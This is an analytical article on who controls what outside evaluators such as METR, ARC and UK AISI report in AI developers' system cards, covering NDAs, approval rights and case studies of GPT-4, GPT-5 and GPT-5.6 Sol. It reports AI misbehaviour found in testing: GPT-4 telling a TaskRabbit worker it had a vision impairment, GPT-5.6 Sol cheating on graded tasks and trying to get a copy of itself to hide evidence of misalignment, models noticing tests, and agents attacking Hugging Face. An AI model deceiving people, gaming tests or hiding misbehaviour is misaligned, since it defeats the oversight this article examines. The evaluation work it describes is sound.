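# Who Controls What Outside Evaluators Say in AI System Cards

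## What is a system card, and whose findings does it report?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. In it, the developer reports how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such documents for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some developers use the older name, model card, often for a shorter document.

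Most of a card covers the developer's own tests. Many cards also cover tests by third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company that test a model or review the company's claims about its safety. For example, a non-profit may have tested whether the model can copy itself to a new server, or a government institute may have measured how well it breaks into computers. Readers have good reason to give such findings extra weight, since the evaluator does not sell the model. But readers get these findings from the developer's document, and a contract often limits what the evaluator can publish elsewhere. Whether a finding in a card is really the evaluator's own depends on who decided what about the text, which varies a good deal.

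### From model card to system card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) originally proposed the model card as a record of only one to two pages to go with any trained model. Their main concern was bias. Commercial face recognition products had failed on darker-skinned women, and people discovered the fault only after the products were in use. A card would give the model's version and maker, its intended uses and the uses to avoid, the data used to test it, and the results for separate groups by age, sex or skin type. The intended readers ranged from software engineers to policymakers and people the model's errors might harm.

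In this proposal, the developer fills in the card. The suggested headings include ethical considerations and caveats, but none for the results of outside tests. Mitchell and colleagues also let the developer decide how much to disclose, and wrote that the section on a model's details should not oblige a company to reveal private information or its training techniques. Developers still fill in today's system cards and decide how much to disclose in them.

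The name "system card" came into use in 2022. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot card for the ranking of posts on Instagram. Meta argued that a description of one model tells the reader little about what a product does, because a product usually combines several models with other software and human decisions. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) set out the underlying proposal in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy*, used the name for a scorecard that presents the outcome of an audit. That meaning did not catch on, and the system card remained the developer's document rather than an auditor's.

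OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* introduced the format to large language models in 2023. OpenAI credited earlier model cards and system cards as inspiration. Its card covered more than the model because OpenAI's safeguards included usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as changes to the model. The card ran to about sixty pages and covered subjects from false statements to weapons. OpenAI warned that the card was not comprehensive and that the company had cherry-picked the examples to illustrate particular risks.

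People rely on system cards because there is often little else to go on when a model comes out. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and the public got access in March 2023. The card was the main record of the tests done in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that how companies build, test and safeguard these systems remains largely hidden from users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Developers have also publicly promised to publish such documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, for instance, links the card to voluntary commitments the company made to the White House.

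A model can change a great deal during those months of testing. Evaluators test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which may differ from the version customers get. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI analysed two main versions, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one it launched, and often described the risks of the early version. Readers therefore need to know which checkpoint an evaluator tested to understand a finding that "the model" can or cannot do something.

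### Who the outside evaluators are

Several of the best-known evaluators are non-profits. METR (short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests what models can do on their own over long tasks, and says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. SecureBio works on biological risks. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

Others are commercial firms. Irregular is a security company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Faculty is a British AI company that tests models for developers alongside its other business. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), used to be a non-profit. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised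 money from investors and was setting up a product team, though it expected philanthropy to keep funding part of its research.

The main government bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both have tested models before release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluations often gain legitimacy from the evaluator's independence and lack of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. It also argues that the science is too young for such evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A government's findings therefore cover only what its testers could measure at the time, and they are not official approval of the model.

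Cards do not always make clear which of these bodies did what. In a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, often leave out how they worked, and sometimes do not name them. They also found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and only a few get early access to a model.

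### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

One of those few was ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), which later became METR. Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the systems companies are building may one day be very dangerous, and that the aim was to have someone check whether they are safe before companies release them.

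OpenAI brought ARC in as part of its red teaming, in which more than 50 outside experts deliberately tried to make GPT-4 fail. ARC tested whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help. According to OpenAI, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this agent, running on a rented cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing another language model on a new server. In an example that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied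 that it had a vision impairment.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. OpenAI disclosed the limits of this result in the detailed part of the card. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have the final version, which had a longer context and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that a reliable judgement of the launched model would need new experiments on that model with ARC's own fine-tuning.

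The overview at the front of the same card is less precise. OpenAI writes there that ARC's "preliminary" evaluation concluded that the current model is "probably not yet capable of autonomously doing so", but doesn't mention which versions ARC had. Both passages are hedged and neither is plainly false, but someone who read only the overview would think the finding was about GPT-4, when ARC's evidence was about earlier versions.

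ARC also ran tests on Claude, Anthropic's model, and some observers took the two exercises for audits. METR later wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and said it did not provide meaningful oversight. METR's reasons were that there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release, that ARC lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that the work took place under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars the evaluator from sharing confidential information without the company's consent. ARC had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies.

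An NDA can cover more than the test results. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy inside the organisation. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer they are working with, and they use a code name. This is METR's internal policy for preventing leaks, but it also suggests how little an outsider could know about an evaluation that nobody chose to announce.

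ARC did publish a report on GPT-4 and Claude, which METR lists with a date of 17 March 2023, days after GPT-4 came out. ARC had no right to disclose its findings, so the companies presumably agreed to the report. The terms were never seriously tested, because ARC's main finding was reassuring. If GPT-4 had managed to set up copies of itself on rented servers, ARC could have told OpenAI, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

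### Where a finding can end up

ARC's result on GPT-4 appeared both in a passage the developer wrote about ARC's work and in ARC's own publication. In other cases, the developer may print a passage that the evaluator wrote, while still choosing where it goes and what surrounds it. Or the finding may go into a private report that only the company sees.

Evaluators' own reports have become fairly common. METR's list has fifteen entries between March 2023 and September 2026. METR marks twelve as partnerships with a developer and the other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, as having no company involvement. It says the developers' system cards discuss its work further, so readers can sometimes compare what the evaluator published with what the developer chose to include.

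A public report can also draw on private ones. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each of four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote a single public report.

### What editorial control consists of

Editorial control is the power to decide what goes into a published text, how it is worded, and when or whether it appears. It is useful to treat these as separate powers because different parties can hold them, although people often speak of editorial control as one thing that an evaluator either has or lacks. The table applies this distinction to ARC's findings in the GPT-4 card.

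| Power | What its holder decides | Who held it for the GPT-4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Which tests to run, on which checkpoint, with what access | ARC ran the tests; OpenAI set the access |
| Conclusions | What the results mean | ARC, as OpenAI relayed them |
| Wording | The sentences that state the conclusion | OpenAI |
| Emphasis | What goes in the overview and what goes further back | OpenAI |
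| Timing | When readers get the finding | OpenAI |
| Redaction | Which facts to take out | OpenAI |
| Publication | Whether the finding appears at all | OpenAI |

ARC may well have commented on drafts, but the card was OpenAI's document and OpenAI made the final decisions. In the 2026 pilot, the roles were nearly reversed. METR wrote the public report and the companies had no right to approve its publication, but they could remove non-public facts about themselves. An evaluator can therefore be free to state its conclusion without being allowed to publish all the evidence for it.

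Control over emphasis is probably the hardest of these powers for a reader to notice, because a developer can use it without writing anything false. The two versions of ARC's result in the GPT-4 card are an example, whatever the reason they differ. Control over methods is also easy to overlook. If the developer offers only one checkpoint, the evaluator can be free to write anything about it and still miss the problem. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that this applied to the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

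Developers have legitimate reasons to hold some of these powers. Companies have trade secrets, and Meta pointed out in 2022 that too much detail in a card could help someone attack the system it describes. Evaluators cut their own texts for similar reasons. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals explained that it had removed complete transcripts of its test agents and detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses from a report because these might help others build more capable agents. A gap in a published report is therefore weak evidence of pressure from a company. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. That seems like the right limit, though a dispute over a fact can easily become a dispute over what the fact implies.

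In most cases outsiders cannot check how much control the evaluator had over what a system card says about its work. The same authors report that evaluations typically take place under one-off, confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Passages in two system cards may look alike even though the evaluator drafted one and had no say over the other.

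## How does an outside finding get into a system card?

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what to test, and the developer provides a version of the model. The evaluator runs its tests and reports back privately. Someone then drafts a passage for the card, and the developer reviews it and publishes the card with the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes much of this process from the company's side and includes excerpts from its contracts. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes external testing practices that its members have used or considered. The Forum doesn't attribute the practices to particular companies, and it notes that members' approaches often differ. Its report explains a good deal about scope and access but very little about who writes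 up the results.

### Agreeing the scope

OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about a capability. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the company ran and interpreted its own tests. OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey about it. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios of their own with a version of the model that answers even harmful requests. They scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their ratings went into OpenAI's own assessment, whereas an independent evaluator such as METR reaches a conclusion that OpenAI then has to report in the card.

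The developer largely decides which of these it wants, from whom and when. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the depth of outside testing should depend on the risk, so a targeted check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. That is reasonable, since few organisations can do this work well. But if the developer asks no outsider to look at a particular risk, the card contains no outside finding on it, and few readers will notice.

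The contract also settles much of what the evaluator can publish before any test has run. In the excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the contract's terms, as well as whatever OpenAI shares. The evaluator may use its work in non-commercial research publications only with OpenAI's prior written approval. Outputs of "non-public models" are also confidential. That term covers any model snapshot that isn't public when the evaluator wants to publish, so a result from an early checkpoint can stay confidential after the finished model has launched. A different excerpt exempts research results from the generally available version and ends confidentiality for most other information after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an evaluator's actual terms may differ.

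### Getting access and running the tests

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models it intends to release, and provides more access where it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, it supplied early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own test results. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helps evaluators catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

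Outside evaluators are often short of time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on 7 August and includes SecureBio's results for versions dated 13 July and 26 July. METR's evaluation took three weeks. An evaluator that found something worrying late in that schedule would have had little time to repeat the test on a newer version.

The developer also influences how evaluators run their tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) emphasises the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI therefore gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent.

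The token budget also affects the score. In a cyber evaluation by UK AISI that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says that evaluators should report such a result as a lower bound. If a card gives the score without the budget, readers may well take it for the most the model can do. Through this guidance, OpenAI influences methods that readers may assume are entirely the evaluator's, though the guidance tends to raise the capability that evaluators measure and so would be a poor way to hide a danger.

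The evaluator has the most control during the tests themselves, when it makes many judgements that a short summary can easily omit. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI uses this case to argue that reports should show which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

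### From private report to published passage

The developer usually sees the findings before anyone else. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. Lucas Sato of METR mentioned the interim report when a reader asked about redactions in METR's public report. METR had removed some context about the interim report, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and details of an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered about how it had trained the model. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

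Someone then has to write the passage about the finding in the card. OpenAI says that it includes summaries of outside evaluations in its cards and supports evaluators in publishing more detailed work of their own, but it does not explain who drafts the summaries. The passage about METR in the GPT-5 card refers to METR in the third person throughout, and a reader cannot tell whether METR drafted any of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces the corresponding passage as OpenAI's own summary and links to METR's report. This is an improvement because readers know whose wording they are reading. The passages on UK AISI, Apollo Research and Irregular in the same card have no such label.

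OpenAI reviews and approves evaluators' publications, which it says is to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. It does not mention any right for evaluators to approve what the system card says about their work. Evaluators may well see drafts of the card in practice, and a company that misreported a well-known evaluator's work would risk a public correction, but only if the evaluator were free to publish one.

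A system card can also change after it is published on release day. An earlier preview version of the GPT-5.6 card had no section on UK AISI's cyber tests, but the version dated 9 July 2026 does. There, UK AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous model. The tests may have finished after the preview came out, but people who judged the model from the preview card did not have this result. OpenAI also added a section on chain-of-thought monitoring to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, more than eight months after that model came out.

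### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. The main safety question was whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the models to reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning itself to estimate the worst case. It argued that few outsiders had the infrastructure or expertise to repeat the experiments, so they would be more useful examining its methods and results.

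The review took several weeks. OpenAI shared records of its test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and the reviewers responded with structured recommendations, some of which led to changes in the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI then recorded in its paper and in the system card which recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others.

This process resembles peer review of scientific papers and has a clear advantage over an ordinary summary. The developer still writes the card, but readers can see where an outside expert wanted something different and judge the company's reason for declining. When OpenAI rejected a recommendation from the private report, the recommendation still appeared in the public one.

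The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewers who work within the developer's own framework can find flaws in the design of a test, but cannot catch errors that only show up when someone runs it. The gpt-oss reviewers could criticise how OpenAI estimated the worst case, but they had no independent estimate to compare it with.

### GPT-5: a fairly faithful summary

METR's passage in the GPT-5 card is long and contains much that a company might prefer to leave out. It covers gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. METR tentatively concluded that this model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities or sabotage AI development, or to copy itself and operate outside human control. METR thought these conclusions would probably still hold after some further incremental development.

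In the system card, OpenAI reported a time horizon of around 2 hours 15 minutes and included the uncertainty, a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. An automated monitor reviewed 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but METR's staff read some of the model's reasoning and found that it sometimes identified that it was in a test and adapted to it. In one case it correctly identified the task as one of METR's. OpenAI also explained that METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests on purpose, although METR considered this unlikely for current models.

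The card also shows how far METR relied on what OpenAI told it. A table lists the assumptions behind METR's assessment next to examples of OpenAI's statements. OpenAI said, for instance, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR had no obvious way to check such statements. The card even includes METR's criticism that by the time METR got access, the best time to act on any serious risk it found would already have passed, because the risks include internal use of the model and theft of its weights.

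The GPT-5 system card did omit some details of METR's evaluation. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that its automated review of GPT-5's reasoning "detected many cases of the model cheating". The card mentions only that METR's full report includes, among other things, examples of reward hacking and other misalignment, so readers learn that the model cheated but not that it did so often. The card's passage on METR also leaves out the terms of the evaluation, including the NDA and OpenAI's right to approve METR's report.

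The GPT-5 system card agrees with METR's main conclusion. When METR evaluated a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it restated its GPT-5 finding that further incremental development was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication. The card was clearer than METR's report about which GPT-5 model METR tested. When a reader asked, Sato replied that it was gpt-5-thinking and that the card was more explicit about this.

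### GPT-5.6 Sol: three figures become none

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to summarise because it did not produce a usable measurement. METR had good access for an outside evaluator, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. But the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

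METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures. METR also calculated the result with them counted as successes, and again with them excluded. Excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

| | METR's report | OpenAI's summary in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon if cheating counts as failure | About 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) | No figure |
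| Time horizon without the cheating attempts | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) | No figure |
| Time horizon if cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | No figure |
| Reliability | None of the figures is a robust measurement | The result is not a robust measurement |
| Rate of cheating | Higher than any public model METR had evaluated on this harness | Unusually high |
| Possible causes | The model's own tendencies, and also the prompts and task wording | Better instruction following and training for persistence, in OpenAI's view |
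| Fully automated AI research | METR does not believe the model would enable it | METR judged that the model would not enable it |
| What visible misbehaviour implies | Reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect problems; a better-behaved future model might have learned to hide them | Not mentioned |

OpenAI kept the most important caveat, that the measurement was not robust, and told readers that it depended heavily on how cheating was treated. There is also a good argument for leaving out the figures, since METR trusted none of them and "270 hours" would have made an easy and misleading headline.

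Still, the words "not robust" do not show how far apart the figures are. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, purely because of a choice about scoring, but a measurement that was off by a third could also fail to be robust. Six weeks before the card came out, OpenAI had recommended that evaluators' reports show how much a capability estimate depends on decisions of this kind. METR followed that advice in its report, which the card links to, but people who read only the card could not tell how large the problem was.

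OpenAI also added its own explanation of the cheating, which takes up about a third of its summary. Introducing it with "we believe", OpenAI suggests that the model may have become better at following instructions and more persistent in trying to finish a task, and says that its internal experiments support this. The explanation may be right, but METR did not give it, and a hurried reader of a section headed "External Evaluations" could think it did. The explanation also fits only part of what METR described. Persistence could explain why a model exploits a flaw to finish a task, but it less obviously explains the incidents, which OpenAI had shared with METR, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

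OpenAI's summary also makes a smaller change, to METR's reasons for its judgement about automated research. METR based that judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It discussed the incident reports separately, as evidence of how the model misbehaves. The summary leaves out the trend and cites the incident reports instead, so the judgement seems to rest entirely on what OpenAI shared. This probably unintended change makes METR's conclusion look less independent than it was.

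OpenAI's summary leaves out favourable findings as well as unfavourable ones. It does not mention METR's view that the model falls below the company's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, or that detecting so much misbehaviour was a good sign for OpenAI's monitoring. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, pointed out how much of METR's brief report was reassurance of this kind. The more serious omission is the accompanying warning, which readers of later cards would need in order to interpret an improvement. METR wrote that if future models seem to misbehave much less, this could mean that they have learned to evade detection, and that nobody can rule this out with ordinary tests before release, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

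The same card does include caveats on other evaluators' findings. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in its unprompted tests, and the card adds that the model sometimes knew it was in a test, that the tests covered a limited range of scenarios, and that some comparisons with older models are weak because UK AISI could not read those models' full reasoning. Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The card notes that the lower figure could mean the model is less aware of being tested, or just that its awareness is harder to see. OpenAI's treatment of METR's findings therefore did not reflect a general policy of removing uncertainty. OpenAI may have kept the METR passage short because METR's own report was short, or because the result was awkward to explain.

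### What reporting standards ask for

OpenAI's playbook recommends that future standards for evaluation reports require six kinds of detail:

- the claim that the test is meant to support, such as how capable a model is, how it compares with others, or how well its safeguards hold up;
- enough about the tasks for readers to know what skills or failures they test;
- the exact system tested, including its tools and safeguards;
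- the budget, in tokens, attempts, time and money;
- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance;
- the checks for anything that could distort the result, such as cheating, refusals or sandbagging, and how confirmed cases affected the score.

The playbook makes all of this subject to security and confidentiality concerns. It also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its capabilities, although several findings in the GPT-5.6 card are about that tendency.

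STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which researchers proposed in 2025, applies to the developer's own document. Developers who follow it disclose what an evaluation tests, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the evaluation's rigour. The standard includes a reporting template. It began with chemical and biological tests, so it does not directly cover a measure like METR's time horizon, but readers can easily ask the same questions about any passage in a card.

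By these criteria, the passage on METR in the GPT-5 card does fairly well. It names the model, the length of the evaluation, some of METR's access, the interval around the main estimate and the checks for sandbagging. The passage in the GPT-5.6 card names the model and the set of tasks and explains the problem with cheating. It leaves out which versions METR had, that METR could read the raw reasoning, and how the treatment of cheating changed the score. METR's own report, which the card links to, covers those three points, but neither document gives the budget.

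## What may a developer change, delay or block?

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol supplied much of what OpenAI's card left out, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. Publishing separately therefore doesn't always free an evaluator from the developer's control. How much control the developer has depends mostly on the contract.

### Confidentiality, approval and redaction

Under an NDA alone, the evaluator must decide which facts are confidential and keep them out of its report. The developer doesn't have to read the report, but the NDA can define confidential information broadly. The definition in OpenAI's contract excerpts includes the evaluator's own results from unreleased models. One excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires, though the evaluator must then try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts makes an exception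 for a warning that the evaluator thinks the public needs, although a full contract might.

An approval right goes further, because the evaluator can't publish anything until the developer agrees to it. OpenAI's excerpt on research publications requires evaluators to get written approval as well as keep confidential information out, so even a paper with no confidential information needs approval. The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing or set a deadline for an answer. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't include that limit, so an evaluator that signed those terms would have to trust OpenAI to keep to it.

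A redaction right is narrower than an approval right. The developer may remove certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets, but may not rewrite the rest or stop the report. The difference matters most when the two sides cannot agree, because an approval right keeps the report unpublished while a redaction right lets it come out with gaps. A developer with an approval right can therefore press the evaluator to soften passages that contain no secrets, by withholding approval until the evaluator does so.

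When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators' report, which beSpacific reprinted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens by stating that, apart from cuts it points out, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". OpenAI may still have made cuts that the investigators thought unimportant. The statement also does not cover what the investigators never examined, such as earlier episodes during training, which the agreed scope left out.

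### Control over timing

A developer can also keep a finding from readers when it matters most by delaying approval rather than refusing it. METR's log of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation illustrates how little time there is. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and dates the published version 19 November.

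OpenAI's review therefore took five days at most. METR's report on GPT-5 has the same date as OpenAI's system card. There is no sign in either case that OpenAI used its review to delay the report, but an approval right without a deadline would allow a developer to do so. During a delay of a few weeks, most customers and journalists could make up their minds about a new model. The two-year limit on confidentiality in one of OpenAI's excerpts would not help much, since METR reported on three OpenAI models in less than a year.

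A developer may see an evaluator's text before publication without showing the evaluator its own. According to noze, METR did not see OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident before publication.

### METR's note on independence

METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each include a "note on independence". In the reports on the two later models, the note itself is short. METR states that it did the evaluation under a standard NDA and that, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, the company's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. The rest is in a footnote, where METR makes several separate points:

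- METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential material and intellectual property, and that OpenAI was not approving conclusions about safety or risk.
- METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change that it considered problematic.
- METR can freely publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on what is now public.
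- OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.
- The public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The informal understanding covered what OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to look for, but it did not limit OpenAI's legal rights. Such an understanding depends on the people involved, and a finding that threatened a major launch would probably bring in people who had never agreed to it. If OpenAI had then broken the understanding, METR could have objected privately, but the NDA might have prevented it from explaining the dispute publicly.

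The communications team's involvement is also a little odd. Communications staff usually look after a company's public image, and a researcher or security engineer seems better placed to notice that a report reveals a training method. METR does not explain the team's role. They may have been coordinating the launch, but a review purely for confidential material would not obviously need them.

METR describes a narrower power than the one in OpenAI's excerpt on research publications, which requires approval for every publication. It is closer to the power in another excerpt, which exempts results from the version of a model that OpenAI has released publicly. Evaluators have probably worked under different terms, so METR's account may not apply to the other organisations whose findings appear in the same system card.

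METR wrote in its November 2025 report that it could freely publish whatever depended only on "access that is now public". In its June 2026 report, it changed "access" to "information". The earlier wording fits tests that anyone can repeat once the model is released. The later wording extends more naturally to facts that OpenAI has since disclosed, such as an incident described in a system card. METR doesn't explain the change, and it may only have been putting the same thing more clearly. Under either wording, METR can freely publish more only as OpenAI makes more public.

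### What METR removed from the GPT-5 report

Sato explained on the forum LessWrong that none of METR's redactions to the GPT-5 report affected its conclusions or tone. He said they concerned the assurance checklist, the model's reasoning and the interim report. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

There is no good reason to doubt him, but a redaction can make a conclusion harder for readers to check even when it doesn't change the conclusion. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to the checklist had increased its confidence that the capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. The redactions therefore removed detail about evidence that METR had found persuasive.

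As METR summarises them, OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max again refer only to "direct" training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning and to evidence that would "directly" contradict METR's results. This wording matters because the assurances may not cover indirect pressure or evidence. METR believes its summary is accurate, but says that OpenAI gave it more details and that it has not independently verified OpenAI's statements.

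Anthropic has let METR, an outside evaluator, assess some of the redactions in Anthropic's own reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR compared them and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also covers the redactions for the public version. Readers of these reviews still cannot see the redacted passages, but they can read METR's opinion of the redactions.

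### Why readers cannot see whether a developer used its power

OpenAI's contract excerpts confirm that it can have the power to stop a publication. Readers have only METR's word that OpenAI did not use that power against METR's conclusions, and OpenAI approved the text in which METR said so.

That is no reason to think METR was lying. OpenAI approved a footnote saying that it could have blocked parts of the report, and a company set on hiding awkward facts would be unlikely to do that. But readers see only the reports that are published. If a developer approved every reassuring report unchanged and blocked every alarming one, each published report could truthfully state that the developer had changed nothing, and readers would still be badly misled about what evaluators had found.

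Gaps in the public record also don't show whether a developer blocked a report. METR lists its evaluation reports on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list has no entry for GPT-5.4, although METR estimated that model's time horizon and OpenAI has cited the estimate. METR may not have written a full report, but a model would also be missing from the list if its developer had blocked the report.

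An approval right can also affect a report before the developer sees it. An evaluator who knows that a company lawyer will read the draft may leave out a sentence that the company seems likely to reject. METR's assurance covers changes it made "based on their review", which would not include such omissions. There is no evidence that METR left anything out for this reason, though such evidence would be very hard for anyone outside METR to find.

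METR's publications suggest that developers have used their powers sparingly. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes a great deal of cheating by the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, says that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Few evaluators show readers as clearly as METR does how their text changed. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original, and each version has an appendix on the differences between them.

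However, METR's three reports on OpenAI's models all reached broadly reassuring conclusions about catastrophic risk. OpenAI had some reason to object to details but little reason to use its strongest power.

### The case for developer review

METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks of sensitive intellectual property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reviews what developers have reason to protect. The weights of a leading commercial model, the numbers it learned in training, cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. Better designs and training methods also save a lot of money. The paper cites an estimate that they halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stray sentence about a new method could therefore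 help a competitor catch up.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluators need much of what a model's owner wants to keep private, and any such overlap creates a privacy problem. The overlap can include the exact version of the model, a version without safeguards, the training data, the model's internal workings and details of how the developer trained it. An NDA with a review before publication is a crude solution, but it lets the developer share a fact with the evaluator without making it public.

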